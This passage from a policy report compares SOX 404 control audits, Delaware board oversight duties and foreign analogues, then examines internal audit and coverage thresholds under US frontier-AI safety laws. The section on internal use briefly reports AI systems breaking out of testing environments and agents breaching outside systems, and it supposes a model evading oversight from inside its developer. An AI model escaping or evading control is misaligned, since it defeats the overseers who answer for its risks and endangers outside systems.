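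Inspections have enough influence that KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, cheated on them. It hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle the case. The PCAOB has since written a new standard on how firms control the quality of their own work. According to Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, the SEC gave its final approval on 2 November 2026, and the standard takes effect on 15 December.

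### What section 404 costs

Compliance cost far more than Congress expected. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025) puts the average cost in the early years at $7.3 million for larger companies and $1.5 million for smaller ones. Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, was urging Congress to narrow the audit requirement. Costs fell once companies had built their systems, and the PCAOB removed some procedures in 2007. Recent budgets average about $1.6 million and 11,800 hours a year.

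The cost of the control audit is hard to isolate because the auditor charges a single fee for auditing both the controls and the financial statements. The GAO compared the fees of 96 companies from 2019 to 2023 and found that those subject to the control audit paid 19 per cent more than exempt companies, after allowing for revenue. In the year a company lost its exemption, its fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent. They had typically risen by $80,000 the year before, as some companies paid for a trial run. The GAO warned that it could not generalise from such a small sample, and the figures exclude companies' own staff time.

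A fee increase of this size can matter to a small company, though it makes little difference to a large one. A biotechnology company told the GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. An audit committee member at another company said the hours spent testing its controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and blamed the PCAOB's growing demands for documentation. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007.

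The indirect costs are harder to measure. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told Congress that some of these costs may not depend on a company's size, so exempting small companies would not address them. Cunningham cites studies in which companies cut research spending around the time they became subject to the audit, or paid out cash to shareholders to stay below the threshold.

### Whether the accounts became more reliable

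Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compares companies just above and just below the original threshold for complying with section 404. From 2004, companies whose publicly traded shares were worth at least $75 million had to comply, while smaller ones could wait. Companies near the threshold were otherwise much alike, so differences between the two groups probably came from the duty to comply. Some companies had deliberately kept their value below the threshold, so Iliev used earlier share values to predict which would have to comply.

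Companies that had to comply reported more cautious earnings, with fewer of the accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better. But their audit fees nearly doubled, and on balance compliance reduced the market value of small companies. The study's main comparison cannot separate the effect of the auditor's work from that of the managers', because companies below the threshold were initially exempt from both duties. The study also covers the most expensive period, before the 2007 reforms.

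Control reports have a poor record as early warnings. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, found that only about a third of companies that later corrected errors linked to weak controls had reported the weaknesses while their accounts were wrong. The GAO cites a 2023 study in which auditors had given adverse opinions on controls at 34 per cent of companies that later corrected their accounts, either during the period of the errors or the year before. Cunningham cites the audit profession's own research, which found that between 2013 and 2022 only 8 to 26 per cent of control reports that preceded a material correction had identified the relevant problem.

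These studies start with companies whose accounts were wrong, so they miss any company that found a weakness, fixed it and never had to correct its accounts. Cunningham reports that 59 per cent of 733 companies that disclosed material weaknesses up to 2006 fixed them within a year. Cunningham treats this as disappointing, but it also means that most of the companies fixed a serious fault soon after disclosing it.

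Companies may not report weaknesses in their controls because doing so doesn't benefit them. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found no evidence that companies were more likely to be punished for failing to report a weakness. After companies corrected their accounts, shareholder lawsuits and the departure of managers were more common at those that had already reported their weaknesses. The earlier reports may have helped shareholders argue that managers knew about the problem. Any law that requires a company to publish its own failings could create the same incentive.

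Correction rates are an imperfect measure of the audit's value, because companies can correct only the errors that someone finds, and companies without the audit may have more undiscovered errors. According to SEC figures that the GAO reproduces, an average of 2.5 per cent of the smallest companies, which were exempt from the audit, made material corrections each year from 2014 to 2016. The rate was 2.7 per cent for the next size up, which had to have the audit. These similar rates do not necessarily mean that the audit achieved little. Newly listed companies with an exemption had a rate of 4 per cent, though young companies probably make more mistakes anyway.

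In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting had probably improved since the Act and that costs had fallen over time, but that the evidence that the Act caused the improvement was weak. They could not say whether its benefits exceeded its costs. That still seems right for the Act as a whole. There is stronger evidence that section 404 makes managers more careful than that it warns investors of trouble.

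### The dispute over who needs the audit

Since 2010 the government has exempted more and more companies from the control audit. That year Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. In 2012 it added an exemption of up to five years for "emerging growth" companies, which are newly listed companies with revenue below a cap that is now $1.235 billion. The SEC (2020) then exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue and less than $700 million of publicly held shares. Managers at all of these companies must still assess the controls.

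In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed a much larger exemption. It would require the audit only for companies that have had at least $2 billion of publicly held shares for two years in a row and have filed reports for at least five years. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*, the SEC estimates that 26.7 per cent of all listed companies would be newly exempt. That is more than half of the companies that now need the audit.

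The five-year condition would apply to a new company of any size. Under the current rules, Anthropic's auditor should first report on the company's controls in the annual report for 2027, the second after its listing. Under the proposal, the auditor would not have to do so before the report for 2031.

Critics of the audit argue that it costs too much for what it adds and discourages companies from listing. Ann Wagner, the subcommittee's chair, said at a House hearing in June 2025 that companies should not have to plan around "a duplicative audit", according to PYMNTS's *House Committee Hearing Assesses Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Impact on Capital Markets*. Cunningham adds that the work diverts auditors from difficult accounting judgements to paperwork, and that companies design controls to be easy to audit. Supporters of the SEC's proposal can also point out that the companies left in the upper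 group, which would still need the audit, account for 93.5 per cent of the value of publicly held shares, an SEC estimate given in Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*.

The audit of controls is only partly "duplicative", because *AS 2201* requires auditors to test controls that they would not ordinarily test in an audit of the accounts alone. Defenders of the audit also argue that the exemption would remove a check where errors are most common. The GAO reports that exempt companies issued 62 per cent of corrections in 2023, although they made up about half of all companies. David Scott, a Democrat on Wagner's subcommittee, warned that weakening the Act would reduce investors' confidence, particularly in smaller companies.

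In *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026), the audit profession's Center for Audit Quality defends the requirement and credits effective controls with helping to build investors' trust over decades. The profession also has money at stake, since accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Umesh's *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (2026).

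The SEC may not have the power to go this far. Subsection (c) exempts companies outside two size categories "as those terms are defined" in an SEC rule, so the SEC proposes to change the definitions. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, argues that it is unclear whether Congress authorized the SEC to exempt most of the companies Congress had meant to regulate. Georgiev also objects that Congress intended the exemption for new companies to be temporary, while the proposal would make it permanent for any company that stays below the new threshold. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by early December 2026. The SEC's *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026) lists meetings with interested groups as late as 9 November.

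A compromise would be to exempt small companies but not large, newly listed ones. The evidence on costs supports relief for a biotechnology company with little revenue, but not for a very large company just because it listed recently. New companies also have the least tested controls.

### What the method needs, and what AI risk lacks

People have already proposed a version of section 404 for AI. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a study by a US Commerce Department agency, collects suggestions from public comments. One suggestion was that listed companies working with AI should assess their internal controls over AI risk every year and have auditors attest to the assessment. Another was to create an oversight board like the PCAOB. The accounting firm PwC, which could expect to sell such audits, recommended financial reporting as the "gold standard".

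Part of the method would transfer easily. Suppose a developer forbids releasing a model until someone outside the product team has read the test results and signed a form. An auditor could follow one model from training to release, look for the signature, check the date and find out whether the signer had seen the results. This is the same work as checking the second signature at the telephone company, and it would show whether the developer followed its own procedure.

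An auditor's attestation would not show whether a developer's testing procedure was good enough, because AI has no settled measure of error. Accounting rules determine whether a cost belongs in assets or in expenses, so two competent accountants will usually agree that an entry is wrong, but competent testers can disagree about whether a model's answers would give real help to someone building a weapon. It is also easier to put an upper limit on the size of an accounting error. *AS 2201* notes that a company generally cannot overstate an account by more than the amount recorded in it, which helps the auditor separate a material weakness from a lesser one. A developer that skips a test of its model has no comparable figure for the harm it might have missed.

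AI also lacks an agreed framework like COSO's. The US standards agency NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023, but it has no test for whether controls over catastrophic risk are effective. Under section 404, managers judge their company's controls against criteria that someone else wrote, and investors can compare the results. Each frontier developer follows its own framework, so a stricter developer may look worse because it reports more failures.

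The shortage of trained auditors is probably the easiest gap to close. When section 404 took effect, thousands of accountants already knew how to examine controls, yet companies still struggled with the first audits. Few people today can both test a frontier model and apply an auditor's rules on evidence and independence. Illinois will need people with both skills from 2028. Nobody yet inspects AI auditors as the PCAOB inspects accounting firms.

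An AI version of section 404 should also drop the year-end test. A company can correct its accounts in December for an error it made in March, so investors mainly need to know that the controls worked when it drew up the annual figures. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after someone has stolen and copied them, so its managers and auditors would need to report whether the controls worked throughout the year, especially on the days when it released a model.

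## What company law asks of boards about risk

Sections 302 and 404 cover what a company reports to investors, but its directors must also oversee the rest of the business. The most developed law on that duty comes from Delaware, the legal home of Anthropic, OpenAI's operating company and most large American corporations. Delaware's courts have applied the duty in cases about contaminated ice cream and aircraft crashes, but apparently not yet in a case about the dangers of an AI model.

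### Delaware's duty of oversight

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after employees made illegal payments to doctors who referred patients. Shareholders blamed the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that directors must try to make sure important information reaches them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this view in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors can breach the duty in two ways:

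- They completely fail to set up a system for reporting risks to the board.
- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so that they miss or ignore problems that need their attention.

Either way, shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and even gross negligence is not enough. Delaware allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most charters do, but no charter can excuse bad faith. Directors who make a sincere but poor attempt at oversight are therefore safe from liability. The bank in *Stone* had paid $50 million in fines because employees failed to comply with an anti-money-laundering law. Its directors still won because they had put serious resources into compliance and received regular reports on it.

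Courts rarely let shareholders' claims that directors had failed to oversee risk proceed before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case that arose after listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people in 2015. According to Chief Justice Leo Strine's opinion, which drew on company records a shareholder had inspected, managers received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, but the minutes of that year's board meetings mention none of them. The minutes do record a manager's remark that an outside sanitation audit "went well". The board had no committee on food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it and did not require managers to report on it. The court let the suit proceed, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

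Blue Bell's directors argued that the company followed food safety regulations, gave employees safety manuals and commissioned audits. Federal rules require food manufacturers to write a safety plan that analyses possible hazards, much as SB 53 requires AI developers to write a framework. Strine replied that such compliance showed only what managers were doing, not that the board was monitoring safety. A company can therefore meet a statutory duty to evaluate and document risk while its directors breach their duty of oversight.

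Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the case proceed in 2021. The settlement brought the company $237.5 million (Zurn, 2026, *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). Boeing also created a safety committee, agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair.

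In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing jet in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The shareholders listed reports to the directors over 95 pages and argued that nearly all of them were red flags. According to one report, efforts to stop employees wrongly certifying work as complete had not yet led to meaningful improvement. Zurn held that the directors did not need to step in because managers were visibly working on the problem. A red flag must indicate that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster, and it must be closely related to the harm that follows.

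Boeing's board paid far more attention to safety after the first settlement, yet the company still delivered a jet with bolts missing. The threat of liability can evidently put safety on a board's agenda, but courts do not assess whether the board's oversight works.

The duty also applies to officers. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster reasoned that directors depend on officers to send them relevant information in time. He let shareholders pursue a claim that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, had consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Five weeks later the court dismissed the whole case. The shareholders had not stated a valid claim against the directors, and they had neither asked the board to sue Fairhurst nor shown a good enough reason for not asking. Simpson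 Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) points out that the dismissal leaves some doubt about the earlier ruling's weight as a precedent. If courts follow that ruling, an officer in charge of safety testing at an AI developer could be personally liable for deliberately keeping an alarming result from the board.

### Why minutes matter

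Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company. Normally they must first ask the board to sue. To skip that step, they must show with specific facts that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially, for instance because those directors would probably be liable themselves. They must do this before they can question witnesses or demand internal emails.

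Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain company records before they sue. At Blue Bell, the absence of listeria from the board's minutes was the main evidence that the board had heard nothing about it. After the 2021 Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised boards to document their oversight of safety in a form they could give to shareholders. Minutes have mattered even more since March 2025, when Delaware limited most inspections to formal records such as minutes and the papers that directors receive.

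This gives directors a good reason to keep records, but also a reason to make those records reassuring. Minutes that list an "AI safety update" at every meeting would probably help directors in court even if they learned little from the updates.

### Germany's early-warning duty

Section 91(2) of the German Stock Corporation Act, added in 1998, requires the management board to take suitable measures, in particular setting up a monitoring system, to detect early any developments that threaten the company's existence. The management board consists of full-time executives, and a separate supervisory board oversees them.

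The German duty applies without proof of bad faith. At listed companies, the firm that audits the accounts must assess every year whether the management board has taken suitable measures and whether the monitoring system can serve its purpose. The auditor reports the result to the supervisory board but does not publish it. In 2007 a Munich court annulled a shareholder vote approving the management's conduct because the company had not documented its early-warning system.

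The system did not prevent the collapse of Wirecard, a payments company that admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. An early-warning system run by executives is little use when those executives are the threat. In 2021 Germany added a broader duty for listed companies to maintain appropriate and effective systems for internal control and risk management, but did not extend the auditor's check to them.

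### Britain's declaration on material controls

Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, the board should declare in the annual report whether the company's "material controls" were effective on the balance sheet date. It should also describe any that were not effective and what it is doing about them. The provision applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. Unlike section 404, it covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. Each board decides which controls are material, and guidance from the Financial Reporting Council, which writes the Code, mentions controls over new technologies such as AI.

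The Code works on a "comply or explain" basis, so a company may leave out the declaration if it explains why. No outside auditor has to check the declaration. For most companies, the first year under the provision ends on 31 December 2026, and the first declarations will appear in spring 2027. So far, boards have mainly been preparing by choosing their material controls and deciding how much evidence they need. The provision does not apply to London-based Google DeepMind because its parent company, Alphabet, is listed in the United States.

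Provision 29 is the remaining part of a larger reform. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, ministers considered a British version of Sarbanes-Oxley and planned a stronger audit regulator. In 2022 they decided to leave internal controls to the Code, and in 2023 they withdrew draft rules that would have made large companies report more about fraud and resilience. A later government promised a bill to create the regulator but dropped it in January 2026. The British declaration is therefore broader than the American one but has much weaker legal backing.

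### Whether boards must already have AI risk evaluated

Delaware's courts give directors much more freedom over business risk than over legal risk. The closest precedent for AI misuse involves the software company SolarWinds. Hackers had used its product to break into its customers' systems, and in 2022 a judge dismissed an oversight claim against its directors. Zurn restated the principle that, when no statute or regulation applies, the board decides as a business matter how much to spend on preventing crimes by outsiders. A customer who uses an AI model to make a weapon is also an outsider committing a crime. Without an AI safety law, a board that had considered this danger and chosen to spend little on it would probably have been safe from liability.

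SB 53 turned part of this business risk into legal risk. A large developer now breaks the law if it skips an assessment that its own framework requires, so its directors must at least try to find out whether the company follows it. How demanding the framework should be remains largely a business decision. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), which is mainly about companies that use AI, argues that regulation is too fragmented to give directors a reliable baseline. Frontier developers now have something close to one, but regulatory compliance did not protect Blue Bell's directors when they had no oversight system of their own.

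Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, so harm to outsiders counts only as far as it comes back to the company through lawsuits, fines or lost business. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion is about to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the shareholders cannot lose more than the $20 billion the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $200 million. Spending $500 million on a safeguard that removed the danger would therefore benefit society as a whole but be a bad investment for the shareholders.

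German law has a similar gap. A catastrophe that would ruin the developer clearly falls under section 91(2), but the section does not cover damage that victims could never trace back to the company.

Public benefit corporations, whose charters commit them to a public purpose as well as profit, partly avoid this problem. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company both have this form. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the stated purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Directors can hardly do this without some idea of how much harm a model might cause, so it is reasonable to argue that they must have the model evaluated. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

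Enforcement is weak, because the people at risk cannot sue over the balance. Only shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue or, at a listed company, those who own at least 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts will also accept almost any balance struck by informed directors with no conflict of interest. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose and the people it affects, but the statute does not require anyone outside the company to check the report.

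When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained terms that are stronger than the general law of public benefit corporations but bind only OpenAI. The directors of OpenAI's operating company may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can also halt the release of a model.

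### Connecticut's reports to directors

Connecticut's SB 5 makes it harder for directors to claim that nobody told them about a danger. Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to open an anonymous channel for reports of catastrophic risk. At least once a quarter, each developer must share these reports with its officers and directors, along with the updates it gives the employees who made them. The text of SB 5 requires the company to share the reports themselves, although Pao and colleagues describe the directors as receiving summaries. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it. California's SB 53 has had a very similar rule since January 2026.

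Suppose a safety researcher reports directly to the board that the company released a model without a test that its framework requires. This report is much closer to a red flag than Boeing's routine updates because it alleges a specific breach of the law. If the minutes show no response, shareholders have the start of a case that the directors consciously ignored it. A report that a safeguard seems weak would help shareholders less, because it describes a business risk. Under Zurn's reasoning, the directors might not be liable if managers were looking into the safeguard.

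The Connecticut rule has several weaknesses:

- A report can take three months to reach directors, while Boeing's board was supposed to hear about serious incidents within about 24 hours. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company could release a model before its directors learn of an objection to it.
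- Directors do not have to discuss the reports or record a response.
- Morrison Foerster notes that Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk, unlike California's, leaves out a model evading its developer's control.
- The maximum civil penalty is $1,000 per violation, so fear of a shareholder suit probably matters more than the fine.

The rule also depends on an employee noticing a problem and deciding to report it, even with the protection that the law gives whistleblowers.

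### What internal audit would add

Internal auditors investigate without waiting for a complaint. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, defines internal audit as a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance work. The team is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board, usually through the audit committee. At WorldCom, Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team uncovered the false accounting entries.

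Many companies divide responsibility for risk into what auditors call three lines. At an AI developer, the teams that build and release models would manage the risks. A separate risk or safety team would advise and challenge them. Internal auditors would then check both groups' work. They might trace every test result from the past year that crossed a danger threshold to see whether it reached the person who approved the release, and whether it reached the board. At Blue Bell, the same check would have found ten positive listeria tests that never reached the directors.

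Gomez and colleagues distinguish three things internal auditors could examine. Audits of the models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce experts, can delay releases and go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, rely more on skills IT auditors already have. Audits of governance, such as who can override a decision not to release a model, are the cheapest and stay valid the longest.

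A developer with nothing in place should probably begin with governance and systems. Outside organisations already test some models for dangerous abilities, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks developers' wider controls or whether developers follow their own frameworks. They favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, which would limit how many outsiders see sensitive material.

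Many frontier developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about how the company manages systemic risk. That person need not be an internal auditor. In the United States, the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq does not.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Those studies concern ordinary companies, and well-run companies may be more likely to invest in internal audit in the first place. Schuett also warns that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. Capture is a serious danger at a company where the founder dominates the board. The board should therefore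 appoint the head of audit, set their pay and meet them without managers present. It should also record what it did about each serious finding, since shareholders may later ask to see the minutes.

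## Which developers and models are covered, and when

Frontier AI laws apply to far fewer businesses than the requirement to assess financial controls, which covers every US-listed company. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that California's act covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Coverage depends on how much computing power was used to develop the model and how much revenue the company earns.

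### The compute test

California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. A company that trains a model above it is a frontier developer, but one that only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model is not, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the three states' threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, prints its threshold as "10✖26", presumably a misprint of 10²⁶.

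The state laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored automatically, and training makes the behavior that worked more likely.

Engineers estimate the operations in a training run with a simple formula:

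operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, the network does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. If a company trains a model with 500 billion weights on 25 trillion tokens, that takes about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 9.5 × 10²⁵. The model is well over the European threshold but just under the American one. Six months later the company trains it further on programming tasks, using another 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is now 1.01 × 10²⁶, so the updated version is a frontier model.

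If the company had planned that upgrade from the start, California would have treated it as a frontier developer from the day training began, because California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the computing power that a developer "has used, or intends to use". Illinois leaves out the words about intention.

Coverage is less clear if a second company downloads the weights and does the last round of training itself. The combined total still passes 10²⁶ operations, but neither company has used that much alone. On a literal reading of California's definitions, the result is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. A court might avoid this by counting the original training run toward the second company's total. The state laws also do not mention the computing power a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, which the EU act's recitals include in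 the total.

### The size of the company

The states classify a frontier developer as "large" based on a $500 million revenue threshold for the previous calendar year. The revenue of companies under common control counts toward the threshold, so a large company cannot avoid this classification by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

Revenue is an odd way to measure how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up that has raised $5 billion and sold nothing can train a model as capable as any on the market without state law requiring an assessment. A developer whose revenue rises from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 does not count as a large developer until January 2028.

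New York's original act would have covered the start-up because it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators agreed to replace that test with California's revenue threshold when the governor signed the bill, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

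Congress has moved the other way. The draft bill of June 2026 used the $500 million revenue test, as ArcaMax reported, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act combines revenue with spending over the previous 36 months:

| Category | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

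The bill would cover a developer only if it meets both figures. Because these are checked every month, the bill would cover a fast-growing company much sooner than the state laws do. It would still not cover a start-up with no sales. Spending on security and evaluation counts towards the total, which is slightly odd for a safety law.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A large developer only has to look for the dangers that fit the legal definition. The wording is the same in California, Illinois and New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and each part of it narrows the search:

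- **"Foreseeable and material risk".** The developer can ignore dangers that nobody could reasonably anticipate or that are too slight to matter. The laws give no minimum probability.
- **"Development, storage, use, or deployment".** The risk can arise before release. "Storage" brings in the theft of a model's weights.
- **"Materially contribute".** The model does not have to be the only cause of the harm.
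- **Casualties or damage.** Serious injuries count towards the threshold of 50 people just as deaths do. For the $1 billion threshold, property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count.
- **"A single incident".** None of the laws defines this.
- **Three kinds of behaviour.** Besides evading control, the model can qualify by giving expert-level help with one of four kinds of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) or by committing a cyberattack or crime without meaningful human oversight. The only crimes that count are murder, assault, extortion and theft.

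There are also three exclusions. The first covers information that anyone can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This could become contentious for weapons, because a model might assemble a usable method from steps scattered across many published papers. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, and the third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

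Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into a software supplier and wipe the records of hundreds of hospitals, causing $3 billion in damage. Gang members choose the targets and approve each step. This attack seems to fall outside the definition, even though the California legislature named hacking as a danger in its findings. The harm is large enough and comes from one incident, but a cyberattack is not one of the four kinds of weapon, humans supervised the model throughout, and the model never evaded its user's control. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the attack, because the July text adds cyber weapons to the list.

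The gang could also let the model work alone and attack 200 hospitals separately, costing each one $20 million. The model's behaviour would now qualify, but no single incident would come near $1 billion unless a court treated the campaign as one incident. A chatbot that worsened its users' mental illness would fall outside the definition no matter how many of them died.

A narrow definition has a practical advantage, since a developer can design tests for a short list of dangers. Legislators can address other harms in other laws. But the exclusion of supervised cyberattacks looks more like a drafting gap than a deliberate choice.

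### The events that trigger an evaluation

The laws differ in when the developer has to act:

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training begins | Makes the company a frontier developer, but requires no assessment at that point | Company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | Same as the states |
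| Release | Large developer publishes summaries of its assessments by release day | Duty to evaluate applies to models on the EU market | Developer publishes its assessments by release day |
| Substantial modification | Same as a release, but the developer decides what is substantial | Another company that modifies the model can take on the duties | Same as a release, under criteria from the regulator |
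| Internal use | Framework must cover it | Mostly outside the act if purely internal | Framework must cover it, and outside assessors check it at very large developers |
| Fixed dates | Yearly review of the framework; yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | None in the act itself | Yearly review and audit; outside assessment at least every six months for very large developers |

"Release" covers more than a public launch. Under the state laws, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to any third party, unless the main purpose of giving access is to develop or evaluate the model. Illinois also exempts access for research.

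The Illinois General Assembly's text requires large developers to summarise assessments made under their frameworks a year before it requires the frameworks themselves. California's law should fill this gap in practice, since any developer large enough to be covered in Illinois is also large enough to be covered in California.

"Substantial modification" is the weakest trigger. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Illinois act does not define "substantial", and the California and New York laws do not either. Each large developer instead describes in its framework how it will decide whether a modification is substantial. A company that updates its model every few weeks could describe each update as minor, even if the tenth version can do things the first could not.

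The FRONTIER Act does define the term, as a significant change in how a developer deploys the model that "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This is circular, because a developer needs a new assessment when the change necessitates one. The examples are more useful: releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model, or adding a new feature. All three concern deployment, so it is unclear whether further training alone would count. The bill leaves the details to a Commerce Department official, who would have 180 days to write criteria.

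Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to apply, but low-compute fine-tuning that strips out a model's safeguards would fall far below it.

### Why release is too late

A developer may finish training a model in January, start using it internally in February, and release it in June. If the duty to evaluate began at release, the model could write the company's code and use its internal systems for four months before anyone had to assess it. Someone could also steal the weights during that time. A model able to evade oversight would have its best chance to do so inside the company, where it may have access to its own training code and fewer safeguards than the public version.

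Models have already caused security incidents before release. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin said, in remarks published by Lori Trahan's office, that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes further reports from companies that September that AI agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing.

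The state laws partly cover internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews risks before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. But no state law defines "extensively". Ten researchers who give an agent access to the company's servers may create more risk than a thousand employees who use the same model to draft emails. The FRONTIER Act omits the word and applies to any decision to use a model internally.

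Even that would probably not cover an escape during testing, since a developer might not regard a test as "use". A better trigger would be the first time anyone connects the model to the internet or to systems outside a sealed test network. The developer would need only a short assessment at that point, because it cannot do the full set of tests until the model is running.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement does not solve the problem by itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as requiring approval before release, not before training or internal use.

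### Is computing power the right test?

A company can estimate how many operations a training run will need before it spends any money, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. The estimate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the model can do. Large training runs are also expensive, so the duty doesn't fall on universities and small companies. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's own thresholds every year, and the law requires it to consider similar qualities, namely whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

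Outsiders now have trouble verifying whether a model meets the 10²⁶ threshold, because developers seldom publish their training compute. Brookings wrote that no existing model met it and that it was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Crowell & Moring wrote in July 2026 that a handful of models exceeded it. The few months between the two statements cannot explain so large a disagreement. A regulator with access to a developer's records could check quickly, but the public has to rely on estimates.

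The more serious objection is that computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later with an eighth as many, and would have no duties under the state laws. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, to transfer much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power, but the amended version has no such rule.

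A fixed threshold also comes to cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which will be well behind the frontier by then. Brookings reports another concern, that companies will keep their models just below the threshold.

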